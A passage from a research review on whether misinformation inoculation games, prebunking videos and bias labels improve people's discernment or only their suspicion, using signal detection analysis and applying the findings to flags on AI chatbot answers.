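Most inoculation studies have reported average ratings. The misinformation meta-analysis that Loughnan and colleagues criticised also relied on ratings, so even if it had no other problems, it could not have shown whether training improves detection or only raises suspicion.

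Some studies cannot show whether training improves detection or only raises suspicion, because they tested people only on faulty items. Higham and colleagues describe a study in which people watched a short video about a manipulation technique and then tried to identify that technique in a manipulative statement. They did better than people who had not seen the video. But the test included no statements without manipulation, so it could not show whether the viewers would have found manipulation in those too.

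### The case that the games teach suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied ROC analysis to five published papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game on COVID-19 misinformation. Participants had rated true and fake news before and after playing, and most of the papers included a control group that played Tetris or nothing. The original researchers had concluded that the games help people spot misinformation.

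| Change from before to after | Played an inoculation game | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (AUC) | d = 0.17 | d = 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .606) |
| Response bias towards "fake" | d = 0.57 | d = 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .012) |

Players became clearly more suspicious than the control groups, but any advantage in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that the games may be counterproductive if they lead people to distrust accurate news.

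The largest study seemed to be an exception, with the average AUC among its 13,564 players rising from 0.88 to 0.91, but it included only two true stories. One was that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players already rated these an average of 6.10 out of 7 before the game. The fake stories were less familiar, such as an invented pay dispute delaying the last season of *Game of Thrones*. A game that made people doubt all news would lower their ratings of stories they were unsure about but not of the two familiar true ones, which would look like better detection.

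Another study, with 198 people, used true stories as obscure as the fake ones, such as a ten-year low in the Super Bowl's television ratings. Its *Bad News* players became more suspicious, but their AUC barely changed (0.73 before, 0.75 after). The original analysis had left out the true stories and counted the players' lower ratings of the fake ones as a success.

Suspicion alone can make ratings of fake news fall more than ratings of true news, a pattern some researchers had found reassuring. For example, a reader with a d′ of 1 who is very reluctant to call stories fake catches 31% of fake stories and wrongly rejects 7% of true ones. If this reader becomes more suspicious and catches 50%, the share of true stories rejected rises to 16%. Hits rise by 19 percentage points and false alarms by 9, yet the reader is no better at telling true from fake.

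Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point to a similar mistake in research on police line-ups. Showing suspects to witnesses one at a time reduced mistaken identifications more than correct ones, so researchers thought it was the better method. When others used ROC analysis, they found that showing all the suspects together worked better.

The reanalysis doesn't rule out a useful improvement in sensitivity from the games, though. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the effect, which includes both no effect and a useful improvement. Another weakness is that the pooled comparison sets eight groups of players against five control groups, and the largest group of players had no control group of its own.

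The small number of true stories weakens the evidence for both sides, because with only three, one odd headline can change the result. In one *Bad News* experiment, players' average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after the game. In their supplement, Maertens and colleagues (2020) call this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and they mention a related study in which ratings of real news rose.

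It is also unclear what "more suspicious" means. Players may have demanded more evidence before believing a story, or all the stories may have looked more dubious to them. Both changes would lead to the same ratings.

### The case that inoculation improves detection

Two years later, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and came to the opposite conclusion. It found that games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, and that neither made people more sceptical of news in general.

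| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 5 papers | 33 experiments |
| Training | Two games | Games and videos |
| Analysis | Separate scores for each person, then averages | One hierarchical Bayesian model |
| Who ran the original studies | Inoculation researchers | Inoculation researchers |
| Who reanalysed them | Outside critics | Inoculation researchers |
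| Sensitivity | No reliable gain | Better |
| Response bias | More suspicion | No added suspicion |

The two results on sensitivity may be closer than they look. An AUC calculated from one person's ratings of three true stories is very rough. A hierarchical model estimates the differences between people and between experiments together, and pulls extreme scores based on few answers towards the average. Simchon and colleagues also had many more participants, so they may have detected a modest improvement that the earlier reanalysis was too imprecise to find.

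The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, but the choice of test items may be one reason. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested players on two sets of stories and found that *Bad News* made them more suspicious of the set that was harder to judge (d = 0.39) but hardly affected their response bias on the easier set (d = 0.07). If many of the 33 experiments used fairly easy stories, the average shift would be small. The videos may also arouse less suspicion than the games. Separate results for hard and easy stories, and for games and videos, would help test both explanations.

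Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, thinks the new meta-analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works. He praises its preregistration and its open data and code. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group's fake stories share an unrealistic giveaway, people could learn to spot it without getting better at judging real misinformation, and pooling the 33 experiments would not remove the flaw. The critics' reanalysis has the same limitation, because it used studies from the same group.

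Stafford also cites an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues, in which people became more sceptical but not more accurate. He describes it as a test of inoculation, but Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues list it among studies of media-literacy tips. It may therefore be weak evidence about inoculation, although a list of tips is fairly similar to the short introduction that readers in the bias-label studies received.

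### Evidence from outside the dispute

A third reanalysis supports the critics' view, but its evidence on inoculation is limited. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, pooled individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Neither inoculation nor media-literacy training reliably improved sensitivity, and both made people readier to call news false. Paying people for correct answers improved sensitivity by about 0.20 in d′ without making them more suspicious. Some mistakes in these tests must therefore come from lack of effort, which training in what to look for would not fix.

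In the main analysis, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.14, and moved the threshold 0.10 towards "false". For a neutral reader with a d′ of 1, that small shift in threshold would add about 4 percentage points to both hits and false alarms.

Only 729 of the 19,260 people in that analysis had received inoculation, according to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*. The researchers also had to convert ratings into yes-or-no answers, so they treated a 4 on a seven-point scale as a missing answer. They excluded participants with missing answers of this or any other kind, who made up about 28% of the total. People who never choose the middle of a scale may be unusually sure of themselves, so they are a poor group for measuring a change in doubt. The researchers repeated their analysis on a subset of studies with even-numbered scales, which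 have no midpoint, but that subset contained no inoculation data.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, have begun a reanalysis that calculates d′ and c separately for every experiment. By June 2025 it covered 13 experiments on warning labels, media-literacy training and similar measures, but none on inoculation. They concluded then that nobody yet knows whether such measures help people discriminate or only make them more sceptical.

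Pfänder and Altay also analysed 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news in general. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results. In 203, they made more errors on true news than on false. The typical participant was therefore already good at telling true news from false, but slightly too suspicious. Training that only lowers such people's threshold for calling something false would make them wrongly reject more true news.

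Inoculation does not always make people more suspicious of true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that people whose inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better at recognising false claims that argue for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11 standard deviations). Their judgments of true statements stayed about the same, both for statements supporting climate action and for those arguing for delay. This analysis was exploratory and was added because of the dispute over response bias.

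A single figure for response bias can also hide partisan bias. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate a person's overall threshold from "myside bias", the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views. Bias training might make a conservative reader more suspicious of liberal newspapers and less suspicious of conservative ones. These changes could cancel out, leaving the overall c the same even though the reader had become more partisan. To detect this, researchers would have to calculate hits and false alarms separately for liberal and conservative newspapers.

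### Why people need to hear when an item is sound

If training makes people too suspicious, an obvious remedy is to tell them when they have doubted something true. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, tried this in six experiments. The team included two of the leading researchers on *Bad News*.

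In the first two experiments, 191 and 321 people played *Bad News* and then rated a new set of posts. Some, chosen at random, received feedback, which in the first experiment told them whether each post was real, whether they had rated it correctly and which manipulation technique it used, if any. A week later, those who had received feedback judged both misinformation and real news more accurately than those who had played without it.

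The other four experiments took place inside *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, each with 419 to 2,558 players. Players who received feedback again showed better discernment, mainly because they judged real news more accurately. Signal detection measures also showed this improvement, so the result did not depend on using average ratings.

These four experiments are weaker evidence than the first two because they compared players from different periods instead of assigning players to groups at random. In the first experiment, people who received right-or-wrong feedback also had to name the technique used in each post, and that extra practice may have contributed to the benefit.

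It makes sense that real news accounted for most of the gain. A player who finishes *Bad News* has seen many tricks and may start to see them in honest reporting too. The game doesn't correct this, but feedback does the first time the player rejects a true story.

When labels mark only faults, underlines show readers the loaded phrases they missed, but nothing clearly corrects readers who wrongly suspect a fair sentence. They see no underline there and may decide that whoever labelled the article missed something. Over many articles, this could make readers increasingly likely to call sentences biased.

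In principle, the absence of a label can correct false suspicion. In the human-label group of Study 1, most annotators had judged each unhighlighted sentence neutral, so a reader who understood this knew how the annotators had judged every sentence. But readers can easily overlook what a missing highlight means, and a label such as "strongly worded but fair" would be much clearer.

Research on how people learn categories suggests another reason to include sound items. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, explain that people notice what examples have in common when they see several from one category in a row, and what separates the categories when examples of two alternate. Someone who sees only fake headlines might correctly learn that many are emotional, and then treat emotion as a sign that a headline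 is fake. But the researchers cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, in which 52% were negative in tone, 30% positive and only 18% neutral. A reader who distrusted every emotional headline would reject most of these.

Their own training gave participants no tips. Participants studied headlines marked as true or false, then sorted others and found out after each one whether they were right. They saw 64 headlines altogether.

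In the first experiment, with 214 people, the training improved sensitivity, but the evidence was weak. In the second, with 483 people, the researchers added badges for good performance, and the benefit shrank. They suspected that the badges had discouraged people, because the headlines became harder during the training and participants could see themselves doing worse. In the third experiment, 438 people started with the hardest headlines and finished with the easiest, and the evidence of improvement was strong. This result fits the researchers' explanation but does not show that discouragement caused the smaller benefit in the second experiment.

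An earlier attempt with 42 headlines and a simpler design had failed. Examples of both kinds, with feedback, can make people more perceptive, but whether they do seems to depend on details that designers cannot yet predict.

### What happens when faults are rare

About half the sentences in Study 1 were biased. In some of the *Bad News* studies, 18 of the 21 test stories were fake. Outside an experiment, faults may be far less common, and then the same skill gives much worse results. If p is the base rate, the share of a reader's accusations that are right is:

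pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The table applies this to the neutral and suspicious readers from the start of the section, first with half the items faulty, then with 2%.

| Reader | Accusations that are right, 50% faulty | Accusations that are right, 2% faulty | Faults caught in 1,000 items, 2% faulty | Sound items accused in 1,000, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 4% | 14 of 20 | 302 |
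| Suspicious | 63% | 3% | 17 of 20 | 490 |

With 2% of items faulty, the suspicious reader catches three more faults than the neutral reader but makes 188 more false accusations, and has a lower F1 score (0.06 against 0.08). A training programme that looked slightly beneficial in the laboratory could therefore be slightly harmful in use, even if it affected people's judgment the same way in both places.

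The 2% is an illustration, and the real figure depends partly on what counts as an item. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, as Stafford reports. That is close to the rate in the experiments, where half the items were faulty. But if an answer has 20 sentences and one is wrong, the base rate for a user who checks each sentence is 5%. The rate also varies between news articles, and a partisan opinion column may contain more biased sentences than neutral ones.

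How suspicious a reader should be also depends on what mistakes cost. If a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, signal detection theory gives the best threshold as:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (pk)] / d′

When half the items are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is the neutral one, c = 0. When 2% are faulty, the neutral threshold is best only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and the suspicious reader's threshold is best only if a miss is about 81 times as bad.

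Raising suspicion is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who overlooks an invented drug dose could kill someone, while a needless check takes a minute. For news readers, missed errors and false alarms are probably much closer in the harm they do. Wrongly dismissing an accurate report about vaccines, for example, can do as much harm as believing a false one.

People who train on sets in which half the items are faulty practise spotting faults, which is useful anywhere, but they also get used to finding one in every second item. Faults are rarer in most of what they will read, so if they keep the same threshold for calling an item faulty, most of their accusations will be false. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling people how common faults are outside the training set, or by ending with a practice set in which nearly every item is sound.

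A better threshold helps only to a limited extent, however. At a base rate of 2%, a reader who catches 69% of the faults would have to cut false alarms from 31% to 1.4% for half of their accusations to be right. That would mean raising d′ from the 1 assumed here to about 2.7, and none of the pooled results shows an improvement close to that size.

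## How far training carries to new topics and new techniques

Those pooled results combine tests that closely resemble the training with tests that hardly resemble it. Experiments suggest that a lesson about a technique carries over to new topics, though the effects are usually small. There is less evidence on new techniques, and it is harder to interpret, because people have sometimes improved more on techniques their lesson left out than on the one it covered.

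### Why a lesson on technique should work on new topics

A lesson on technique teaches readers a cue, a visible feature that tends to accompany bias. In "a wave of immigrants flooded the country", the cue is the comparison to a natural disaster. The headline phrase "a tsunami of benefit claims" has the same cue on a different topic, so a reader can recognise it without knowing anything about benefits.

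A lesson in misinformation techniques is only worth giving if the same techniques recur, and they do. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cite a systematic review which found that most misinformation shares a few features, including cherry-picked evidence, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

For news bias, the most direct evidence is the telescope test by Spinde and colleagues, in which labels on political and crime news helped readers detect bias in a science article.

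A cue can be less useful in a new topic, however, even if readers remember it and spot it just as easily. Suppose that in political news, emotional words appear in 70% of biased sentences and 20% of neutral ones. A reader who calls every sentence with an emotional word biased will have a d′ of about 1.4. In reporting on cancer or war, neutral sentences often need words such as "deadly" and "devastating". If half of them contain such a word, and 70% of biased sentences still do, the same rule will give a d′ of only about 0.5.

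Training seems to work much better when the lesson and the test match in both topic and technique. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) studied 521 British adults in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*. About half watched a short video on emotional manipulation in headlines, followed by climate examples such as changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. All later rated four extreme and four ordinary climate headlines from 1 (not manipulative at all) to 7 (very manipulative).

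The inoculated group rated the extreme headlines 2.01 points higher than the ordinary ones, compared with 1.09 points in the control group (d = 0.68). Both groups rated the ordinary headlines almost the same (3.33 and 3.31), so a general suspicion of climate news cannot explain the result. Inoculation experiments with a looser match between lesson and test have found much smaller gains in discernment, but they also used different lessons and headlines, so the match may not be the only reason. Showing a third group the same video without the climate examples would have shown how much those examples contributed.

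### When the cue changes too

Cross-protection is harder to achieve because the cue changes along with the content. Knowing about disaster metaphors doesn't directly help a reader recognize a fake expert, who may use calm language. If the training helps anyway, the reader must have learned something more general, such as a habit of asking how a writer is trying to persuade them.

Researchers use the terms "umbrella protection" and "blanket of protection" for several kinds of transfer, some much easier than others.

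| What changes after the lesson | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | The belief under attack | A new argument against yearly check-ups |
| The topic | The technique | Disaster metaphors about benefits instead of immigration |
| The attitude | The kind of pressure | Pressure to binge drink instead of pressure to have unprotected sex |
| The technique | Only the intention to mislead | A fake expert instead of a disaster metaphor |

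Confusing different kinds of transfer can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using inoculation to teach people how to deal with AI systems, and cites Banas and Rains for the finding that inoculation gives umbrella protection. That finding concerns protection against new arguments that attack an opinion people already hold. It does not show that a user who has learned to notice flattery in a chatbot's answers will also notice a made-up statistic.

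### *Bad News* tested on real posts and headlines

The six techniques in *Bad News* are discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation (setting groups against each other), impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Most earlier tests of the game used posts that researchers had invented, but Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) used real ones in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*. From March to September 2020, they surveyed visitors to the game's website before and after they played.

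In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of nine social media posts. Six posts each used a different technique from the game. The one that used emotion read "Horrific TV show inspiring suicide, says filmmaker". One post made a false claim about the coronavirus, and two carried true stories from Reuters and the Associated Press.

In the second experiment, 968 players rated the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before the game, and eight new headlines after it. The false headlines did not explicitly use the game's techniques, so spotting those techniques should not have helped.

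| | Experiment 1: techniques from the game | Experiment 2: false headlines without them |
|---|---|---|
| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | How reliable? | How accurate? |
| Average rating of false items | 2.58 before, 2.22 after (d = −0.37) | 2.52 before, 2.41 after (d = −0.10) |
| Average rating of true items | 5.35 before, 5.18 after (d = −0.10) | 4.58 before, 4.58 after (d = 0.01) |
| Discernment | 2.78 before, 2.96 after (d = 0.10) | 2.06 before, 2.18 after (d = 0.08) |

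The game worked only slightly better on the material it had covered than on new material when measured by discernment, which accounts for trust in both true and false news. The difference was much larger for false items alone, but players in the first experiment, which tested the covered material, also lost some trust in true news, while players in the second did not.

Discernment improved by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these gains, calculated from the published statistics, is about −0.08 to 0.20 points, so the game may have helped much more with taught techniques than with new ones, or no more at all.

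The 0.37 also looks large partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They divided the average change in ratings by the spread of the players' individual changes, and this spread shrinks when each player's score averages more posts. The first experiment averaged seven false posts, and the combined effect was larger than the largest effect for any single post, 0.27. The second experiment averaged only four false headlines.

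Even the small drop in the second experiment came from only one of the two sets of headlines. The researchers randomly assigned players to see set A before the game and set B after it, or the reverse. People who had already played rated set A's false headlines at 2.41, while people who had not yet played rated them at 2.66. For set B, the ratings were 2.40 and 2.36. A further test showed that any drop for set B was probably smaller than d = 0.20.

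Discernment nevertheless rose on both sets, by 0.16 points on A and 0.10 on B. On set B, the gain came from true headlines, which players rated 4.36 before the game and 4.50 after. That rise could easily be due to chance (p = .078), and it is hard to see why a lesson about manipulation would make people trust true headlines more.

Neither experiment had a control group that did not play, so practice alone might explain both gains in discernment. These gains are about as large as the control groups' gain in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis (d = 0.09, on a different measure).

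Practice is especially hard to rule out in the first experiment because players rated the same nine posts before and after the game. Only two of those posts were true, and ratings fell reliably only for the one about Brexit. Players who had trusted the false posts most before the game improved most. This could be because the game helps those who need it, or because people with extreme scores on a first test tend to score closer to the average on a second, whatever happens in between.

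A fair comparison of taught and untaught material would use the same questions and equally difficult items for both. One of these experiments asked about reliability and the other about accuracy, and they used different items. The second experiment also didn't test a new technique, because its headlines were false but used no particular technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues make this distinction too, and suggest that future studies teach one technique, such as conspiracy theories, and test people on a different one, such as impersonation.

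### Six videos and their effects on other techniques

*Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. The researchers made six videos of 60 to 90 seconds, each covering one technique, and randomly assigned people to watch one of these or a control video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated posts involving three techniques. The researchers could therefore compare ratings of the same posts by people who had learned about the technique used in them and people who had learned about a different one.

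The first study had 1,583 British participants and covered polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The second had 1,603 American participants and covered three fallacies: whataboutism (answering an accusation by pointing to someone else's bad behaviour), moving the goalposts (demanding different evidence once an opponent has met the original demand) and the straw man (distorting an opponent's position). In the straw man video, a politician wants to leave young skateboarders alone unless they commit a crime, and a rival says this politician "supports old ladies being run over".

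For every manipulative post, the researchers wrote a counterpart that covered the same subject without using the technique. Each participant saw one version or the other and rated how manipulative it was.

The first two columns of figures below show each video's effect on posts about its own technique, compared with the control video. The last column lists any other techniques for which the video reliably improved discernment.

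| Video | Rating of manipulative posts | Discernment | Better discernment on other techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | d = 0.41 | d = 0.20 | Fake experts (0.22) |
| Conspiracy theories | d = 0.30 | d = 0.17, not reliable | None |
| Fake experts | d = 0.21 | d = 0.02, not reliable | None |
| Whataboutism | d = 0.22 | d = 0.16, not reliable | Moving the goalposts (0.25) |
| Moving the goalposts | d = 0.23 | d = 0.04, not reliable | Whataboutism (0.19) |
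| Straw man | d = 0.29 | d = 0.23 | Whataboutism (0.37), moving the goalposts (0.23) |

All six videos improved detection, meaning viewers gave higher ratings to manipulative posts that used the technique. Only the polarisation and straw man videos also reliably improved discernment. The goalposts video raised ratings of harmless posts almost as much as ratings of manipulative ones (0.19 against 0.23), so it seems to have increased viewers' general suspicion more than their ability to tell the two apart.

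An exploratory analysis that allowed for differences between individual posts was more favourable. It found that every video except the one about moving the goalposts slightly improved discernment for the technique it covered.

Two of the six videos reliably improved discernment on the technique they covered. Of the 12 possible pairings of a video with another technique in the same study, 5 also showed a reliable improvement. On fake experts, whataboutism and moving the goalposts, viewers of a video about something else did reliably better than viewers of the video about that technique.

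Biddlestone and colleagues point out that techniques often overlap. A post might misrepresent an opponent's position to shift the blame, which makes it both a straw man and whataboutism. Someone who had learned about straw men could then recognise the straw man in a post that the researchers had classed as whataboutism. This would explain much of the transfer among the three fallacies, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the polarisation video helped with fake experts.

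Some videos may also have taught better than others. Viewers argued more with the goalposts video than with the others, and Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that some viewers found it confusing or disagreed with it. In its main example, a game show contestant argues that cows cannot lay eggs, and an opponent objects that a farmer saw one do so two weeks ago. The straw man video has a simpler story and improved discernment on all three fallacies.

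Another possibility is that any video about manipulation puts people on their guard, while a video about freezer burn does not. A control video that only warned viewers about manipulation would show how much the specific lesson adds. Alertness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the fake experts video did not reliably improve discernment on any of the three techniques. The suspicion it created did carry over to new techniques, raising ratings of harmless posts by 0.28 in the polarisation set and 0.22 in the conspiracy set.

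The choice of harmless posts may have hidden some learning. One post said that the oil company Exxon had known about the damage from fossil fuels since the 1950s but had paid for media stories to distract from it. Biddlestone and colleagues concede that this describes a real conspiracy. A viewer who applied the lesson about secret plots to this post would have scored lower on discernment.

These results indicate that people can improve on techniques they have not studied. But most of the transfer was between fallacies that easily occur in the same post, so a lesson may not help with an unrelated technique.

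### Older studies of related attitudes

Earlier research on cross-protection tested whether defending one attitude also protects related ones. In *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors*, Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012) ran a three-phase experiment with 120 participants, inoculating young adults against pressure to have unprotected sex. The treatment helped them resist that pressure and also pressure to binge drink, which it did not cover. From the start, people with cautious views on one behavior tended to have cautious views on the other, with a correlation of 0.53.

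*Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* reports a similar experiment with 118 participants. Inoculation protected people on two of three untreated topics. On those two topics, inoculated participants also felt more threatened and produced more counterarguments than the control group, and the counterarguing seemed to account for most of the protection.

Both experiments were small. With about 60 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison is likely to detect an effect only if it is about d = 0.5 or larger, so the researchers may have missed a smaller effect of the treatment on the third topic. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only large differences reach statistical significance.

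Because these participants had attitudes to defend, the studies provide evidence of transfer between related beliefs, but little evidence about whether someone who can spot one kind of biased wording will spot another.

### How techniques differ in their effects on readers

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) helps explain why transfer between techniques might be difficult, although it does not test transfer because its participants received no training. Each of the 5,121 participants, from Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland, saw eight statements about climate change. Half the statements were true. Three were plain, and each of the other five used one of seven persuasion techniques. An appeal to authority, for example, might begin "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment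 that".

The table shows how much agreement changed, on a six-point scale, when a statement used the technique. The figures for false statements are sums of the published estimates.

| Technique | Change for true statements | Change for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Thought-terminating cliché ("It's that simple") | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Loaded language | −0.11 | −0.11 |
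| Casting doubt on people's knowledge or motives | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Bandwagon ("99% of the population already knows") | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Appeal to authority | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Without any training, people were already put off by insults, even when the accompanying claim was true, but appeals to authority made them agree slightly more with false claims. A lesson in distrusting insults would probably not help them with appeals to authority, because the support of renowned scientists looks like a good reason to believe something and often is one.

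The persuasion techniques reduced people's agreement with true statements by 0.15 points on average, but had no reliable overall effect on agreement with false ones. Training that made people react more strongly to every technique could therefore reduce agreement with true statements further. Bruns and colleagues recommend teaching people about such techniques, but warn that more vigilance may lead to "overgeneralised scepticism".

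Bias labels partly avoid this difficulty because loaded wording is itself the fault readers are trying to find. When readers judge whether a claim is true, its wording is only a clue. Many AI failures require readers to judge truth, and a chatbot can phrase a false answer more modestly than a correct one.

### What this predicts for flags on AI output

Nobody in these experiments learned from AI flags, so any prediction is tentative. Users who have seen a kind of failure flagged should be modestly better at spotting it in a new subject, perhaps by a d of 0.1 to 0.25. At 0.2, the average trained user would do better than about 58% of untrained users. The advantage should usually be smaller for a new kind of failure, unless it shares visible features with the old one, as the fallacies in the videos did.

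Suppose someone often asks a chatbot about medical problems. When it answers, "This rash is eczema, and the cream will clear it up within a week," a flag explains that this is too certain because several conditions cause similar rashes. After a few dozen flags like this, the user asks about a rental dispute, and the chatbot replies, with no flag, "Your landlord has to return the whole deposit, and you will win if you sue."

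The user has a fair chance of noticing that the answer is too confident. It predicts an outcome while ignoring facts that could change it, such as damage to the flat or the terms of the lease, just as the medical answer ignored other causes of a rash. But some legal answers deserve confidence, such as a court's fixed deadline for appeals. The user learned nothing from the medical flags about which legal questions have certain answers, so they may distrust a correct deadline as well as the overconfident prediction.

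The wording of the flags probably affects how much the user learns. From a flag that only corrects the diagnosis, the user learns a fact about one rash, while a flag that identifies the error as overconfidence gives them something to look for in other answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives some reason to worry about flags that only correct. It found that conversations with a chatbot that corrected false beliefs made people believe less misinformation, but did not leave them with a lasting ability to tell true from false. Flagging answers from several subjects might also help, because a user who sees overconfidence only in medical answers could think it is limited to medicine.

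A user who has learned from dozens of flags to distrust a chatbot's overconfident tone could still be misled by a carefully qualified legal answer that cites *Harlow v. Pettifer Estates*, a case that does not exist. An invented citation may have no visible cue, and the training could even make the user more likely to trust this answer, because it admits doubt and names a source. The user could discover the mistake by searching for the case, but the flags about overconfidence would have given them no practice in checking citations.

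## Whether people use the training unprompted, and how long it lasts

A user who has learned to recognise overconfident answers still has to think of looking for them. Almost every experiment described so far removed this step, because the researchers asked people to rate items for bias, manipulation or reliability. In the telescope test by Spinde and colleagues, readers had to find the biased phrases themselves, but they knew that this was their task. People reading the news or asking a chatbot for a summary have no such instruction.

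### Noticing that the lesson applies

To catch a fault unprompted, a reader has to think of checking the item and then judge it correctly. If a reader checks a share q of the faulty items and recognises a share H of those, then:

share of faults caught = q × H

The share of faults a reader catches is the share of items they check (q) multiplied by the share of faults they find when they check (H), ignoring faults obvious enough to notice without checking. A survey question prompts nearly everyone to check, which brings q close to 1, so the survey measures only H. Suppose that without the question, a reader checks one item in ten. Training that raises H from 50% to 60% would raise the share of faults caught from 5% to 6%. Training that leaves H at 50% but gets the reader to check two items in ten would raise it to 10%. A lesson could therefore do well in a survey but barely change what people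 catch in everyday reading, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues came closer than most researchers to testing everyday reading. They asked people to browse Yourfeed, a research website that imitates a social media feed, as they usually would. Partway through, the site showed a video of about 90 seconds that nobody could skip. Some people, chosen at random, saw a lesson on emotional manipulation, and the others saw a video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. Everyone then went back to scrolling. The researchers recorded how long each post stayed on the screen and whether people liked or shared it.

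They ran four randomised experiments with 3,832 people in total. The main difference between the experiments was what people saw after the video.

| People | Feed after the video | Did the lesson reduce sharing of emotional posts? |
|---|---|---|
| 953 | 80 real tweets | No reliable change |
| 962 | 60 real tweets | No reliable change |
| 951 | 60 invented posts, covering five manipulation techniques | No reliable change |
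| 966 | 27 invented posts, with emotional manipulation the only technique | Yes (d = 0.16) |

In the last experiment, the lesson cut the odds of sharing a manipulative post, relative to a neutral one, by about 20%. People shared roughly 12% of the posts, so the chance of sharing a typical post would fall from 12% to about 10%.

The results with real tweets are weaker evidence against the lesson than they seem, because Wang and colleagues used a language model to score how emotional each tweet was and, as they point out, an emotional tweet need not be manipulative. Someone who understood the lesson would have no reason to stop sharing emotional tweets that aren't manipulative, such as a friend's sad news.

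The result from the feed with five techniques is harder to dismiss, because its manipulative posts came from earlier experiments in which people who had watched the same video recognised the technique when asked. When those posts appeared among others that used personal attacks or scapegoating, the video no longer reliably reduced sharing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other posts distracted people from the video's lesson, whereas a feed of clear examples helped them consolidate it.

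Even so, a reliable result with one feed and an unreliable one with another does not establish that the lesson's effect differed between them. In the feed with five techniques, the lesson reduced likes by d = 0.12 (p = .057), not far below the 0.16 for sharing in the simpler feed. The result for likes weakened when the researchers left out inattentive participants. People viewed manipulative posts for slightly more or slightly less time, depending on whom the researchers excluded.

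### Direct questions on YouTube and Instagram

The same lesson had looked more successful on YouTube. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran two videos as advertisements, one on emotional language and one on false dichotomies. Within 24 hours, some viewers got one multiple-choice question about which manipulation technique, if any, a headline contained. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as if a country could have only one of them.

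The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos. Viewers were right more often. The gap between the two percentages, measured by the statistic h, was 0.09, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 54.5%. For the emotional language video alone, h was 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points. Before the study, the researchers set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful.

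The test took place on a real platform with real distractions, but the question prompted people to look for manipulation. Every headline also used the technique from the video advertisement it was paired with, so a viewer who just picked the term they remembered from the advertisement would have been right each time.

In the laboratory, the same team had also asked people about sharing. After the emotional language video, people were better at recognising manipulative posts (d = 0.49), but the improvement in which posts they were willing to share was less than half as large (d = 0.21). In a replication, the effects were 0.67 and 0.34. The replication also varied whether the question about sharing came before or after the one about manipulation, and the order made no reliable difference. But each person rated ten posts, so everyone knew from the second post onwards that manipulation was the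 subject.

Among inoculation researchers, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues come closest to replying in their Instagram study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026). They object that people in a simulated feed may not behave as they would on a real platform. They also call the results from simulated feeds mixed, citing a more favourable British experiment with 2,430 people, *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (2023).

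Their own study used a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, followed by a one-question poll about a headline. Of those who had watched at least half the advertisement, 60% identified the manipulation, compared with 38% of a control group, a gap of 21 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 28). Five months later, the gap in a new poll was 22 points (15 to 30).

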